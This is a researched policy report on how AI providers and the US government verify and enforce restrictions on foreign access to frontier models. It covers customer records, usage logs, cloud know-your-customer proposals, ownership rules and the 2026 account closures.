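# Verifying customer restrictions on foreign access to frontier AI models

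## What customer restrictions are and what a provider can see

Customer restrictions on AI models are rules about who may use a model. They apply mostly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments forbid companies to serve certain foreigners, usually out of concern over military use or hacking, and companies set their own limits on customers' countries and owners in their terms of service. The provider, the company that gives customers access to the model, has to enforce both kinds of restriction. Customers of the leading closed models don't receive a copy of the model. They send text over the internet to the provider's computers and get text back.

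That arrangement also determines the evidence available for checking whether a restriction held, which comes from customer records and usage logs. Customer records contain what the provider knows about the customer's identity, ownership, payment and location. Usage logs record the time, account, network address, model and volume of requests, and sometimes their text. How much these sources can prove depends on what the provider sold and through whom.

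### Chips, weights and access

A government that wants to keep advanced AI from a rival can try to control chips, weights and access. Chips are the specialised processors that companies use to train and run models. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever holds them can run the model without its developer. Access is the use of a model that stays on the provider's machines, typically through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send requests and receive answers.

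Export law developed around physical goods. An export licence is a government document that permits one specific transaction. About 95 percent of exported items don't need one, according to the International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Licenses*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations and is the licensing office for most goods with both civilian and military uses. A seller also has to check whether the buyer is a restricted party, meaning a person or organisation that a rule is meant to exclude. Some restricted parties are named on the government's Consolidated Screening List, and others fall under a rule only because of where they are based or who owns them.

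The regulations, as reproduced in Syfert's *15 C.F.R. § 734.13*, define an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States. The definition also covers the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Under this rule, a laboratory in California that shows controlled design files to a visiting engineer from China has exported them to China. According to BIS's *What is a deemed export?*, the rule exempts US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected individuals.

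Export controls apply more readily to chips that are shipped than to chips that are rented out. The law firm Freshfields explains in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) that US controls do not generally stop a data centre from selling remote use of a chip to a customer in a country where the chip itself could not go without a licence, and that operators in South-East Asia and the Middle East have built businesses on this difference. However, BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warned that access to advanced chips for training AI models may need authorisation, because of its potential for military-intelligence or weapons uses in China and other listed countries. A bill called the Remote Access Security Act would give BIS general authority over such rentals. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in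 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), and Freshfields reports that the Senate version was still awaiting a vote at the end of July. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly.

BIS first controlled model weights in January 2025, through a rule that the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised as covering closed models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. The Trump administration then adopted a policy of not enforcing the rule, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq.

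The long-standing position was that remote access to software is not an export. Latham & Watkins trace this to three BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. The last found that no software is exported when customers use a program in the cloud without downloading it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took the opposite position on two Anthropic models, and a customer has sued.

Whatever the courts decide, chips, model weights and API access differ greatly in how much control a provider keeps. A company that ships a chip ordinarily cannot monitor its use or switch it off. Weights are even harder to control because anyone with a copy of the file can make more. With API access, the model stays with the provider, which can log or refuse each request. Under OpenAI's guidance for GPT-5, an organisation whose requests repeatedly score as high-risk gets an error and a warning email, and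 it loses access to the model if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. OpenAI built that system to catch dangerous biology and chemistry requests, but the same mechanism for cutting off access can be used on a customer in a barred country.

A company that rents out chips has some of this control but can see less. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that cloud companies adopt know-your-customer checks, the banking practice of establishing who a client is and who owns or controls it. The companies would also record whom they served or refused and watch for broad patterns, such as use that looks like training a model when the customer had said it would only run one. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) likewise limited the records to key data that would help a regulator validate compliance without compromising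 privacy. A company that sells access to a model can see much more, including the text of each request if it stores it.

### One request by three routes

An engineer at a small software firm who wants a frontier model to find faults in a program can go directly to the developer. She opens an account, enters payment details and receives a key, a secret string that her program attaches to each request. OpenAI classes the resulting account information, billing records, usage statistics and support requests as "system data". She may never have to show an identity document. Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* reports that Anthropic asks only selected users of its Claude models for government identification, and that an outside firm, Persona Identities, carries out the check. In those cases, Persona may hold some of the evidence of identity.

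Her program then sends the request, which reaches the developer with the key, a network address, the name of the model and the text. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or a threat of harm requires it. These logs may contain prompts, responses and the scores automatic classifiers gave them. Approved customers can have their content excluded from the logs, an arrangement the industry calls zero data retention.

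The terms of that exception changed several times in 2026. From 9 June, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required 30 days of data retention for its most capable models on every platform because, it said, some attacks become visible only across many requests. Large customers objected. Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic was letting eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without retention and planned to put the monitoring data in storage the customer controls. OpenAI had announced a similar scheme in August, described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated systems look for patterns across requests, and OpenAI's staff receive the category and severity of an alert but none of the text.

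Zero retention covers content, but OpenAI defines account, billing and usage data as a separate class. The provider may therefore still be able to establish later that, for example, an account sent a million requests in March, even if nobody can still read them. An inquiry that opens in the sixth week after the conversations took place may find only those that somebody had already flagged.

Suppose instead that the engineer's firm buys its software through a cloud platform. The platform now knows the customer, and who sees the requests depends on the platform. On Bedrock, the model service of Amazon's cloud division AWS, AWS says it copies the model developer's software into accounts the developer cannot enter, so the developer cannot see the logs, prompts or answers. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS's *Data retention* provides for storage of up to 30 days and possible review by AWS staff,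 and AWS does not share the content with Anthropic. Anthropic nonetheless decides which Bedrock customers may be exempted from retention.

On Microsoft's platform, Foundry, the customer signs in through Microsoft and pays through the Azure Marketplace, while Anthropic runs the model on either Microsoft's infrastructure or its own. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, when the model runs on Microsoft's infrastructure, retained prompts and answers stay there too, while identifiers, classifier scores, and usage and billing data stay on Anthropic's systems. A first-time customer selects an industry from a menu, so the record shows only what the customer claimed. The restricted Mythos models require a sign-in token from Microsoft's identity service, while other models also accept an API key. Tokens are harder to share than keys because they typically expire after an hour.

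An auditor who examined only Anthropic would find usage data for the Foundry customer but no request logs for the Bedrock customer, though both might be using the same model. Google's cloud resembles Bedrock in that Anthropic leaves retained data inside Google's environment. With Claude Platform on AWS, a second Amazon offering, Anthropic holds the retained data itself.

The third route is through a reseller, and some resellers operate openly. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a gateway that forwards requests to many developers' models. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how its customers can mark each request with a code for the end user. The code must not identify the person, so Vercel advises using a random string or a scrambled version of an internal ID, or a session-only identifier for a visitor who has not signed in. The model developer can then block one abusive user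 without blocking others, but it does not learn the user's name or country. OpenAI recommends such codes but does not require them, and cautions that a block works only if the intermediary stops the same person from opening a new account.

Anthropic has built a fuller record called a "user profile", which can represent an end user or a company to which a platform resells Claude. According to Anthropic, a platform can attach the profile to its requests and send the end customer a link to a verification portal. Without that verification, much of the profile relies on what the reseller reports. For example, the field for when the end customer opened its account holds the date "as stated by the platform".

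Other resellers tell the developer nothing about their customers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that sell access to frontier models in places where the developers do not offer them. Buyers use the service's credentials, so the developer sees one customer where there may be thousands. Using code published with research, Zhang and colleagues found 17 of these services behind 187 academic papers. Individuals without transparent identity information ran 15 of the 17, and only one had a valid corporate registration. Eleven ran on freely available software that manages keys and distributes requests among them. Only the reseller could have a record of the real users, and that record may not survive if the service closes, as four had by the time of writing.

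A buyer in a barred country who pays a reseller for a restricted model may not get that model. In the same study, Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints (a model as offered by one service) at three of the services with a fingerprinting method, which compares a model's answers with those of known models. Nearly 46 percent failed. On a set of medical questions, the model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 37 percent, compared with 84 percent for Google's own. Fingerprint matches are probabilistic, and the results do not extend to the other 14 services.

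### What each record shows

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | The point from which the connection reached the provider | Where the user sits, if the traffic passes through a rented server or a private network |
| Payment card | The bank that issued the card, and usually its country | Who uses the account, and who repays the cardholder |
| Passport | The holder's name and a nationality | Other nationalities, residence, employer |
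| Company register | That a company exists, and its legal owner | The beneficial owner, the individual who ultimately controls it |
| API key | Which account the request belongs to | How many people hold the key |
| End-user code from a reseller | That several requests share a user, if the reseller is honest | The user's name and country |
| Time and volume | The rhythm and scale of use | Its purpose |
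| Text of prompts and answers | What the customer asked for and got | What the customer did with it |

Even a passport is not enough to establish whether a customer is a foreign person. Under the working definition in Boston College's *Key Definitions*, US persons include lawful permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, so someone with a Chinese passport and a green card is not a foreign person. For people with ties to several countries, the export regulations go by the most recent citizenship or permanent residence, which a single document may not show. The same definition counts any entity incorporated under US law as a US person, which would include a Delaware subsidiary of a foreign group. A company can therefore fall outside a restriction on foreign persons but within one on foreign ownership.

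Checking several fields against one another makes a false location harder to maintain, because a customer pretending to be in Germany needs a German card, a German registration and a connection from Frankfurt, not just the card. But almost all of these fields describe the account, so a willing front man with genuine papers will pass the checks while somebody else writes the prompts.

### What becomes of the answers

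Distillation can get around a restriction even when a provider checks customers perfectly before granting access. It means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a copier who repeatedly queries a closed model through its public API and trains a substitute to match the answers. The weights never leave the developer's machines, so measures against weight theft do not help and a provider needs separate defences. The student gains some of the teacher's abilities, and its owner can run it anywhere.

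Verification therefore involves three separate questions: whether the customer was who it claimed to be, whether it was allowed access, and what happened to the outputs. Answering one does not settle the others. A user who signs up under a false name in a permitted country has lied but has not broken a country rule. A firm that gives its true name and address may still be banned because of an owner several companies up the chain. A customer that is truthful and permitted can pass the model's answers to someone the provider would have refused.

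Customer records can help answer the first of these questions. Answering the second requires the same records and a rule precise enough to apply to them. For the third, the provider has no records of what happens after an answer leaves its machines, so the evidence has to come from inferences about the pattern of requests or from examining the model that somebody later trained.

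## The US proposal to make cloud companies identify foreign customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, verify those identities and keep the evidence. The proposal applied to infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the rental of processing power, storage and networks on which customers run their own software. It would not by itself bar any customer, but it is the most detailed official design for the customer records that any later check on a restriction would need.

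The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) gives hacking as the main reason for the proposal. Foreign hackers rented American servers to steal data and spy, and could quickly move to other servers. Some rented through foreign resellers, who might not track their customers' identities and so might have little to give investigators. The proposal was based on two presidential orders. Donald Trump's order of 19 January 2021 called for identity checks. Joe Biden's AI order of October 2023 added checks by foreign resellers, and reports on foreigners who use American cloud services to train large AI models.

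### What would go into the customer file

Each provider would write a customer identification programme, a set of procedures suited to its size, products and risks. Under the rule text, reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, the provider would first decide whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. If they are, the identification duties end. The proposal also counts anyone located in the United States as a US person, so a Chinese engineer visiting California would qualify, although the deemed-export rule treats her as foreign.

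A beneficial owner is an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer, or who owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. If an investor in Shanghai owns the Delaware subsidiary of a foreign group, the provider has to identify him, even though the subsidiary is a US person. The test works less well when ownership is divided. Five investors with 20 percent each all fall below the threshold, so the provider has to judge whether any of them has "substantial control", a phrase the department asked the public to help define.

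For each foreign customer or foreign beneficial owner, the provider would collect:

- the full legal or business name, a street address and the places from which the customer will use the service
- for a company, the jurisdiction that governs it and the names of its beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone number
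- the network addresses used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each access

The provider would verify the customer's identity before opening an account, through documents, other methods or both. It would need a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. It would not have to collect passport numbers or other national identifiers, because the department thought that checking them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary. The provider would also need procedures for failed verification that cover when it refuses the account, when it allows restricted use in the meantime and when it closes an existing account. Its procedures would also have to include periodic rechecks and require customers to report new beneficial owners.

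The provider would keep all this, a copy or description of each document, and a note of how it resolved any discrepancy for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it. OpenAI ordinarily keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for only 30 days. A year after an account closed, an investigator could still learn who had held it and which IP addresses they had connected from, but the records would not show what they had run on the servers.

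### What the government would receive

The files would stay with the provider until law enforcement asked for them. Each year, the provider would send the Commerce Department a certification that describes its methods, lists its foreign resellers and gives its number of customers. The certification would also give the number of foreign accounts whose holders the provider has not verified, and the date it would close each one if verification keeps failing.

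A false identity that passed the check would not appear in that count. To find one, somebody would have to re-examine a sample of accepted accounts. The department could require a provider to submit its written programme within ten days, assess its compliance and request an audit of its "processes and procedures". It asked the public whether audits should be required in every case and whether outsiders should carry them out.

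Resellers in the United States would have the same duties as the original provider and could adopt its programme. For resellers abroad, the American provider would have to ensure that each ran its own programme. If the provider learned that a foreign reseller had failed to correct a problem, it would have 30 days to end the relationship. The department weakened this arrangement by specifying that a foreign subsidiary of an American cloud company is not itself a US provider. A subsidiary that resold its parent's servers might still come under the reseller duties, but one that ran its own data centre abroad apparently would not.

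The proposal would also let the Secretary of Commerce prohibit accounts for a foreign country, or attach conditions to them, after finding that people there were making significant use of American cloud services for hacking. The same power applied to named foreign persons. Such a measure would lapse after a year unless the Secretary extended it, and providers would have at least 180 days to comply. Providers would use their customer records to enforce these measures, since they cannot close the accounts of people from a given country without knowing which accounts those are. Violations carried civil penalties of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and wilful violations carried up to 20 years in prison.

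Separately, a provider would have 15 days to report a transaction that could result in a foreign person training a large AI model with potential uses in hacking. The report would name the customer and include the identifying data the provider held on file, along with the estimated number of computing operations, the training's start and end dates, the type of chip, and the customer's arrangements for keeping the finished weights secure. The duty would apply only if the provider had "knowledge" of such a transaction, which the department defined to include awareness that one was highly probable. For example, an American company that invested in a foreign firm partly through computing credits would have to report if it had reason to believe the firm would use the credits to train such a model.

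The text did not give the size at which a model became reportable. The department would publish technical conditions later and revise them as the technology changed.

### A narrower scheme

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had suggested a threshold the year before, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted thorough identity checks only for customers who bought as much computation as developers had used to train models such as GPT-4 or Claude 2. Only a few models had reached that level, and GPT-4's training had cost an estimated $50 million. The government would review the threshold regularly, because better methods can produce the same capability with less computation.

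A cloud company can estimate how close a customer is to the threshold without looking at the customer's data. It bills by the chip-hour, and multiplying chip-hours by the chip's speed gives an upper limit on the operations performed. Egan and Heim proposed warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without having passed the checks would lose access. They expected few borderline cases, since most customers would use either far less than the threshold or clearly more.

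Cloud companies would report to the government only those customers who fit a high-risk profile. The profile might include being on a US sanctions or export list, having directors with ties to a country of concern, having unexplained funding, or requesting much more computation than the leading models needed. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers, because a provider keeps some control over the chips it rents out.

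The scheme's proponents conceded several weaknesses. A customer can split a large project into pieces below the threshold or spread it over several cloud companies, much as people break up deposits of more than $10,000 to avoid bank reports. Cloud companies could share information to catch this, but competition law may limit what rivals can share. Shell companies can hide a customer's owner. Providers cannot tell from chip-hours whether a customer is training a model or running one, and some offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see what the customer is doing. Models small enough to fall below any sensible threshold can also be dangerous. The scheme covered only the development of models and left the computation used to run finished ones for later work.

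The Commerce Department's proposal was much broader. Its identity checks had no threshold and applied even to free trials, although each provider could adjust its procedures to the risk. Egan and Heim had mentioned combining the two approaches, with light checks for everyone under Trump's order and full checks at the frontier.

### Objections and replies

i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), filed on behalf of web hosts, data centres and domain registrars, argued that a rule about foreigners would become a rule about everyone. A provider can't tell that a customer is foreign until it has identified her. The department had partly accepted this: each programme would collect basic data from all prospective customers, and only the verification of identity was reserved for foreign ones. But a provider would still have to use "reasonable due diligence" on anyone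 who claimed to be a US person. A cautious company facing heavy fines might well ask everybody for documents.

The two sides disagreed most about cost. The department assumed that a check would take about 20 minutes and cost $39, and that each firm would open between 100 and 1,000 affected accounts a year. i2Coalition responded with a survey of global banks, in which one customer review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. Those reviews are only loosely comparable, because banks examine clients for money laundering and the proposal required much less. An unnamed member of the coalition estimated that a smaller company would need a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a programme. That estimate is more relevant, but the firm had an interest in the answer. None of these figures came from a cloud company that had run such a programme.

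The department estimated that the proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The upper figure was a count of telecommunications resellers, most of which it did not expect to be affected. i2Coalition thought a different census category, with more than 17,000 businesses, fitted better. It also noted that the department planned to monitor all the affected companies with two full-time employees. By comparison, Egan and Heim report that the US Treasury unit that enforces the equivalent rules for banks had funding for 350 staff. They also report that banks largely ignored their reporting duties until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985.

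The President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee raised a more basic objection in September 2023, concluding that identity checks of this kind "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign attackers. An attacker can use a stolen identity, break into a legitimate customer's account or rent a server outside the United States. The committee also expected identity checks to enlarge the market for fraudulent credentials. Its conclusion was a judgement, since it reported that nobody had briefed it on rigorous studies of the alternatives.

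The argument is stronger for hackers than for companies that train large models. A hacker needs a few cheap servers for a short time and can abandon them. Someone training a frontier model needs thousands of chips in one place and, according to Egan and Heim, usually has to negotiate the order with a sales team. These conditions make a false identity harder to keep up.

i2Coalition also denied that its members could report foreign AI training, because they don't monitor what customers run. It asked the department to let them rely on the customer's own statement. Egan and Heim's answer was that the size of the order, the type of chips and the way the customer wants them connected are all known to the provider and give a fair indication of the purpose. That is enough to prompt questions, but it would not prove what the customer trained.

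Privacy groups had different concerns. CDT (2024), which campaigns for digital rights, supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American infrastructure but objected to the reporting of subscriber information. The Consumer Choice Center complained in *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) that the rule endangered consumers and free speech online. i2Coalition pointed to people under repressive governments who rely on private networks and file storage. Nearly all of them would be foreign persons, so they would face the full checks. The proposal did require providers to restrict the files to staff who needed them, which offers some protection against leaks but none against a lawful request from the US government.

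Large companies wanted a narrower rule or none. Microsoft had publicly recommended identity checks for users of advanced AI in 2023, but it asked the department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" from the proposed rule, according to *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted the government to revise or rescind Trump's original order.

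The department's proposal partly addressed such complaints. Providers that ran an approved programme for detecting and deterring abuse would be exempt from the identity checks, though they would still have to report AI training. i2Coalition considered the exemption almost worthless because the programme would have to look for suspicious identity documents, which a provider could do only if it collected them.

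### What became of the proposal

When the comment period closed on 29 April 2024, Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected final rules before the end of the year, but none were issued that year. AGORA still listed the text as proposed and not enacted in March 2025. By then Trump had returned to office and revoked Biden's AI order, which was the basis for the training reports and the duties for foreign resellers. Trump's own 2021 order, the basis for the identity checks, remained in place. AGORA's entry does not show whether the department has since withdrawn or revived the identity checks.

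Later measures used export controls to address rented computers. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which was the first to control model weights, also contained a red flag on AI training services. In export law, a red flag is a warning sign that a company must investigate before going ahead. This one had little practical force because the Trump administration decided not to enforce the rule.

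In January 2026, a new rule on chip export licences added conditions about remote end users, the people who use an exported chip over a network. The rule revived customer identification, but only for exports that need a licence. An American cloud company that installs its chips in the United States does not export them, so it has no licence application to which the government could attach these conditions. If passed, the Remote Access Security Act would give the government more direct power over rented chips.

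### Renting a computer and querying a model

All these measures focus on access to computing power. The 2024 proposal defined an IaaS product as one with which the customer can "deploy and run software that is not predefined". This plainly covers renting a server and installing one's own model on it, but it doesn't cover sending questions to Claude or GPT through an API, at least on an ordinary reading, because the developer has chosen the software and the customer supplies only text.

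In a 2021 consultation, some companies had asked the department to leave out cloud services that offer finished software, while others had wanted the broadest possible definition. The department's definition depended on whether customers could run their own software, but its commentary also counted services that pass on or store web traffic, where customers arguably run nothing. The boundary was therefore not entirely clear, and a regulator might have used the commentary to argue that model access was covered too. That argument would be easier to make where a model service also gives customers a machine on which to run their own code.

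The rules on resale do not extend a cloud company's identification duties to the users of an AI developer that rents its servers. The developer is the cloud company's customer, and if it is an American company with American owners, those duties end there. The developer's users have no account with the cloud company. i2Coalition asked the department to confirm that a business which builds an application on rented servers is not a reseller of those servers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* likewise described software companies that rely on rented infrastructure as "less immediately affected".

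Whether a foreign customer is identified could therefore depend on how she reaches the model. An engineer who queried a model through Amazon's Bedrock would probably use an account that can also rent servers, so Amazon would have to verify her identity. If she went directly to the developer, the proposal might not require the developer to keep any record of her. The reseller duties would also not apply to the proxy resellers that Zhang and colleagues studied, as long as they sold only access to models.

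The scheme is just as poorly suited to detecting distillation. A foreign company that trained a student model on rented American servers might trigger a training report if the model was large enough. The report would give the number of operations, the dates and the chips. It would have no specific field for the source of the training data, although the department could ask for it under the general heading of "training practices". A company that collected the teacher's answers through an API and trained the student on its own chips would not appear in any report.

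Extending the rule to model access would raise a further legal problem. The proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and i2Coalition argued that the Act does not allow regulation of the cross-border transmission of "information or informational materials". That argument is debatable for a rented server, but it would be harder to dismiss for a service whose only product is text sent to the customer.

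## How AI companies restrict customers by country and ownership

The 2024 proposal dealt with rented computers, so it would have left most users of AI models unidentified. AI companies wrote most of the rules restricting foreign access to the models, and they enforce them as contract terms. These rules began as lists of countries. In 2025 Anthropic added a rule about who owns the customer, and in 2026 it started asking some users for a passport.

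### Country lists and the rule on owners

OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* lists where customers may use its services. The list omits China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran and North Korea. OpenAI may block or suspend the accounts of customers who use its services, or offer access to them, outside the listed places. In 2024 the company cut off API traffic from China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. Because the list covers only location, it does not exclude a Chinese company's office in Singapore. Google also limits developers' use of its Gemini API to a published list of regions.

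Anthropic had a similar list and found that companies from barred countries were getting around it through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organisation controlled through ownership from an unsupported country, wherever it operates, including those "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly" by companies headquartered there. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever its staff abroad would prefer. It also feared that subsidiaries would use Claude for distillation. The Decoder described this as the first such policy from a major US AI company, and Tom's Hardware reported lost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".

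Anthropic's commercial terms make the regional policy part of the contract and extend it to the customer's own users. A barred subsidiary that opens an account therefore breaches the contract, and Anthropic can close the account. The breach does not by itself mean that the subsidiary has broken export law.

A new version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026, and several Russian outlets reported it as a new ban. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the May and November versions and found the same list of countries in both. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presented most of that autumn's changes as clarifications. Meduza summarises the rules as excluding people who are physically in an unsupported region, companies registered there, and companies in which people or organisations from there hold a controlling stake. Employees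 of a company registered in Russia are excluded even when they work in a permitted country, which the 2025 announcement had not mentioned. According to Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026), the ban on Russian-controlled organisations also covers Claude models on cloud platforms.

### Place, passport and owner

A provider can test where a user is, what her nationality is, or who owns her employer. The table applies each test to four customers, assuming that Russia and China (including Hong Kong) are the restricted places and that the provider knows all the facts.

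| Customer | Location test | Nationality test | Ownership test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Russian citizen in Berlin who works for an independent German firm | Allowed | Barred | Allowed |
| An American visiting Hong Kong for a US firm | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| A Singaporean in Singapore who works for a Shenzhen company's subsidiary | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
| A French consultant in Paris who passes the answers to a client in Moscow | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

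Anthropic's policy restricts customers by location, ownership and place of company registration. It does not restrict them by nationality, which was the basis of the Commerce Department's June 2026 order. According to The Geek's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян*, a Russian citizen who lives in a supported country and works for an independent local company may therefore use Claude.

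Location is the easiest of these facts to check, but also the easiest to fake, because a virtual private network (VPN) makes a connection appear to come from another country. A location test also shuts out everyone in Hong Kong, including accountants and schoolteachers with no connection to the Chinese military or a rival AI laboratory. Nationality is harder to fake, but it is weak evidence of who a person works for. A nationality test would exclude an exile who fled the government in question and admit a Singaporean acting as a front for it. An ownership test catches front companies, provided somebody traces the owners, but it also excludes the staff of legitimate businesses, such as a European carmaker that a Chinese group has bought.

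### Sixty percent of sixty percent

Suppose a firm in Shenzhen owns 60 percent of a holding company in Singapore. The holding company owns 60 percent of a Singapore software firm that wants a Claude account.

The Shenzhen firm's 60 percent stake in the holding company, multiplied by the holding company's 60 percent stake in the software firm, entitles it to 36 percent of the software firm's value, which is below a 50 percent ownership threshold. But the Shenzhen firm can normally decide what the software firm does, because it can outvote the holding company's other shareholders, and the holding company can outvote the software firm's other shareholders. The gap between economic share and control grows with every layer. After four layers of 51 percent each, the firm at the top is entitled to less than 7 percent of the bottom firm's value but still controls it.

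Anthropic's announcement does not explain how to calculate indirect ownership, so a customer's lawyer could argue for multiplying the percentages at each level. That argument probably would not help the software firm, because it falls under the broader rule against control from a barred country. The 50 percent figure is only one instance of that rule.

US sanctions law has a settled method for tracing ownership. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of sanctioned parties, and under its 50 Percent Rule a company counts as sanctioned if such parties own half or more of it. Kharon, a risk-data firm, explains that the calculation "resets" at each level. If the Shenzhen firm were on OFAC's list, the holding company would count as sanctioned too. The holding company's entire 60 percent stake in the software firm would then count as sanctioned ownership, so the software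 firm would also be sanctioned.

Resetting can also allow a customer to pass. Suppose the listed Shenzhen firm owns 40 percent of the software firm directly and 45 percent of a holding company that owns the other 60 percent. Its combined economic share is 40 + 27 = 67 percent. But a 45 percent stake is too small to make the holding company count as sanctioned, so only the direct 40 percent counts and the software firm passes.

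### The affiliates rule

BIS keeps its own lists for export controls, and the law firm Fenwick notes that those restrictions historically did not extend to companies that a listed party owned. In September 2025, BIS issued its Affiliates Rule, modelled on OFAC's test, which extends the restrictions to foreign companies that listed parties own by half or more. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that BIS adds the stakes of different listed parties together, so stakes of 30 percent and 20 percent are enough. Sellers could then no longer rely on checking a buyer's name against the government's screening list, because the list would not include these affiliates.

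BIS's Affiliates Rule and Anthropic's policy have similar ownership thresholds but cover different companies, because BIS looks at whether an owner is on a list and Anthropic looks at the owner's country. If the Shenzhen firm makes toys and is on no list, the Affiliates Rule does not cover its Singapore affiliates, but Anthropic's policy bars them. A joint venture owned equally by a listed Chinese company and a Singaporean partner meets BIS's threshold of 50 percent or more but not Anthropic's "more than 50%", so Anthropic would have to show control by some other means. Control through board seats or management rights can bring a company under Anthropic's policy but does not by itself bring it under BIS's rule. The Affiliates Rule also excludes US companies, so it does not cover the Delaware subsidiary of a listed group, which Anthropic's policy bars.

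The two also differ when ownership information is missing. Under the Affiliates Rule, an exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a foreign buyer must find out how much. If it can't, it needs a licence before going ahead. Anthropic has not announced an equivalent rule for customers whose owners it can't trace.

As of December 2026, the Affiliates Rule is not in force. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce in which Beijing suspended its limits on rare earth exports. In November 2026, BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027*, 2026). Unless BIS acts again, the rule will return unchanged after that date, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). Crowell & Moring advises exporters that they must still investigate a buyer's ownership during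 the suspension.

### What the identity checks collect

Anthropic began checking the identity of selected users in April 2026, when TechRadar reported that the checks would apply to "certain capabilities". According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual must present a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Scans, photocopies and digital IDs are not accepted. The checks now also cover businesses, and the person verifying an organisation provides its legal name, address and registration number, and their own identity document.

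Anthropic's list of things to have ready does not include a shareholder register or any other proof of ownership. The software firm in the example could therefore pass by truthfully giving a Singapore address, a valid registration number and a local director's passport. Anthropic's staff could use the number to find the holding company, and then trace that company to the firm in Shenzhen, but the help page does not mention such a search. By contrast, the 2024 proposal for cloud companies would have required the names of beneficial owners from the start.

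In 2025, OpenAI introduced an organisation check that requires a developer to present a government ID to unlock some advanced models. The check also identifies a person, who may have no stake in the company.

A provider can admit customers one at a time for its most sensitive capabilities. Anthropic gives organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which it expanded by about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. With numbers that small, staff could check each applicant's owners by hand, which would be impractical for every chatbot subscriber.

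### The account closures of 2026

Russian users began to complain of account closures in the spring. CNews' *Нейросеть Claude пошла войной на россиян. Без предупреждения удалены сотни аккаунтов* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had closed "several hundred" Russian accounts without warning, a figure from the news outlet Baza. The users received refunds, which CNews took as a sign that Anthropic had acted on purpose. Other explanations were that the users' VPNs made them appear to jump between countries, or that they had connected Claude to OpenClaw, a third-party AI assistant.

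A larger wave of disabled accounts started on 1 October. Inc. Russia, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that Hong Kong users who had connected through VPNs for months found their accounts disabled. Some had connected through Singapore and used foreign payment details. Emails from Anthropic referred to "suspicious signals". Leonard Lam, who runs an AI training business in Hong Kong, pointed out in *你付了月費，Claude仍可以一夜收回門匙* that the city had never been on the list of supported regions. Anthropic announced no new policy on VPNs, so the most likely explanation is stricter enforcement of the old rule.

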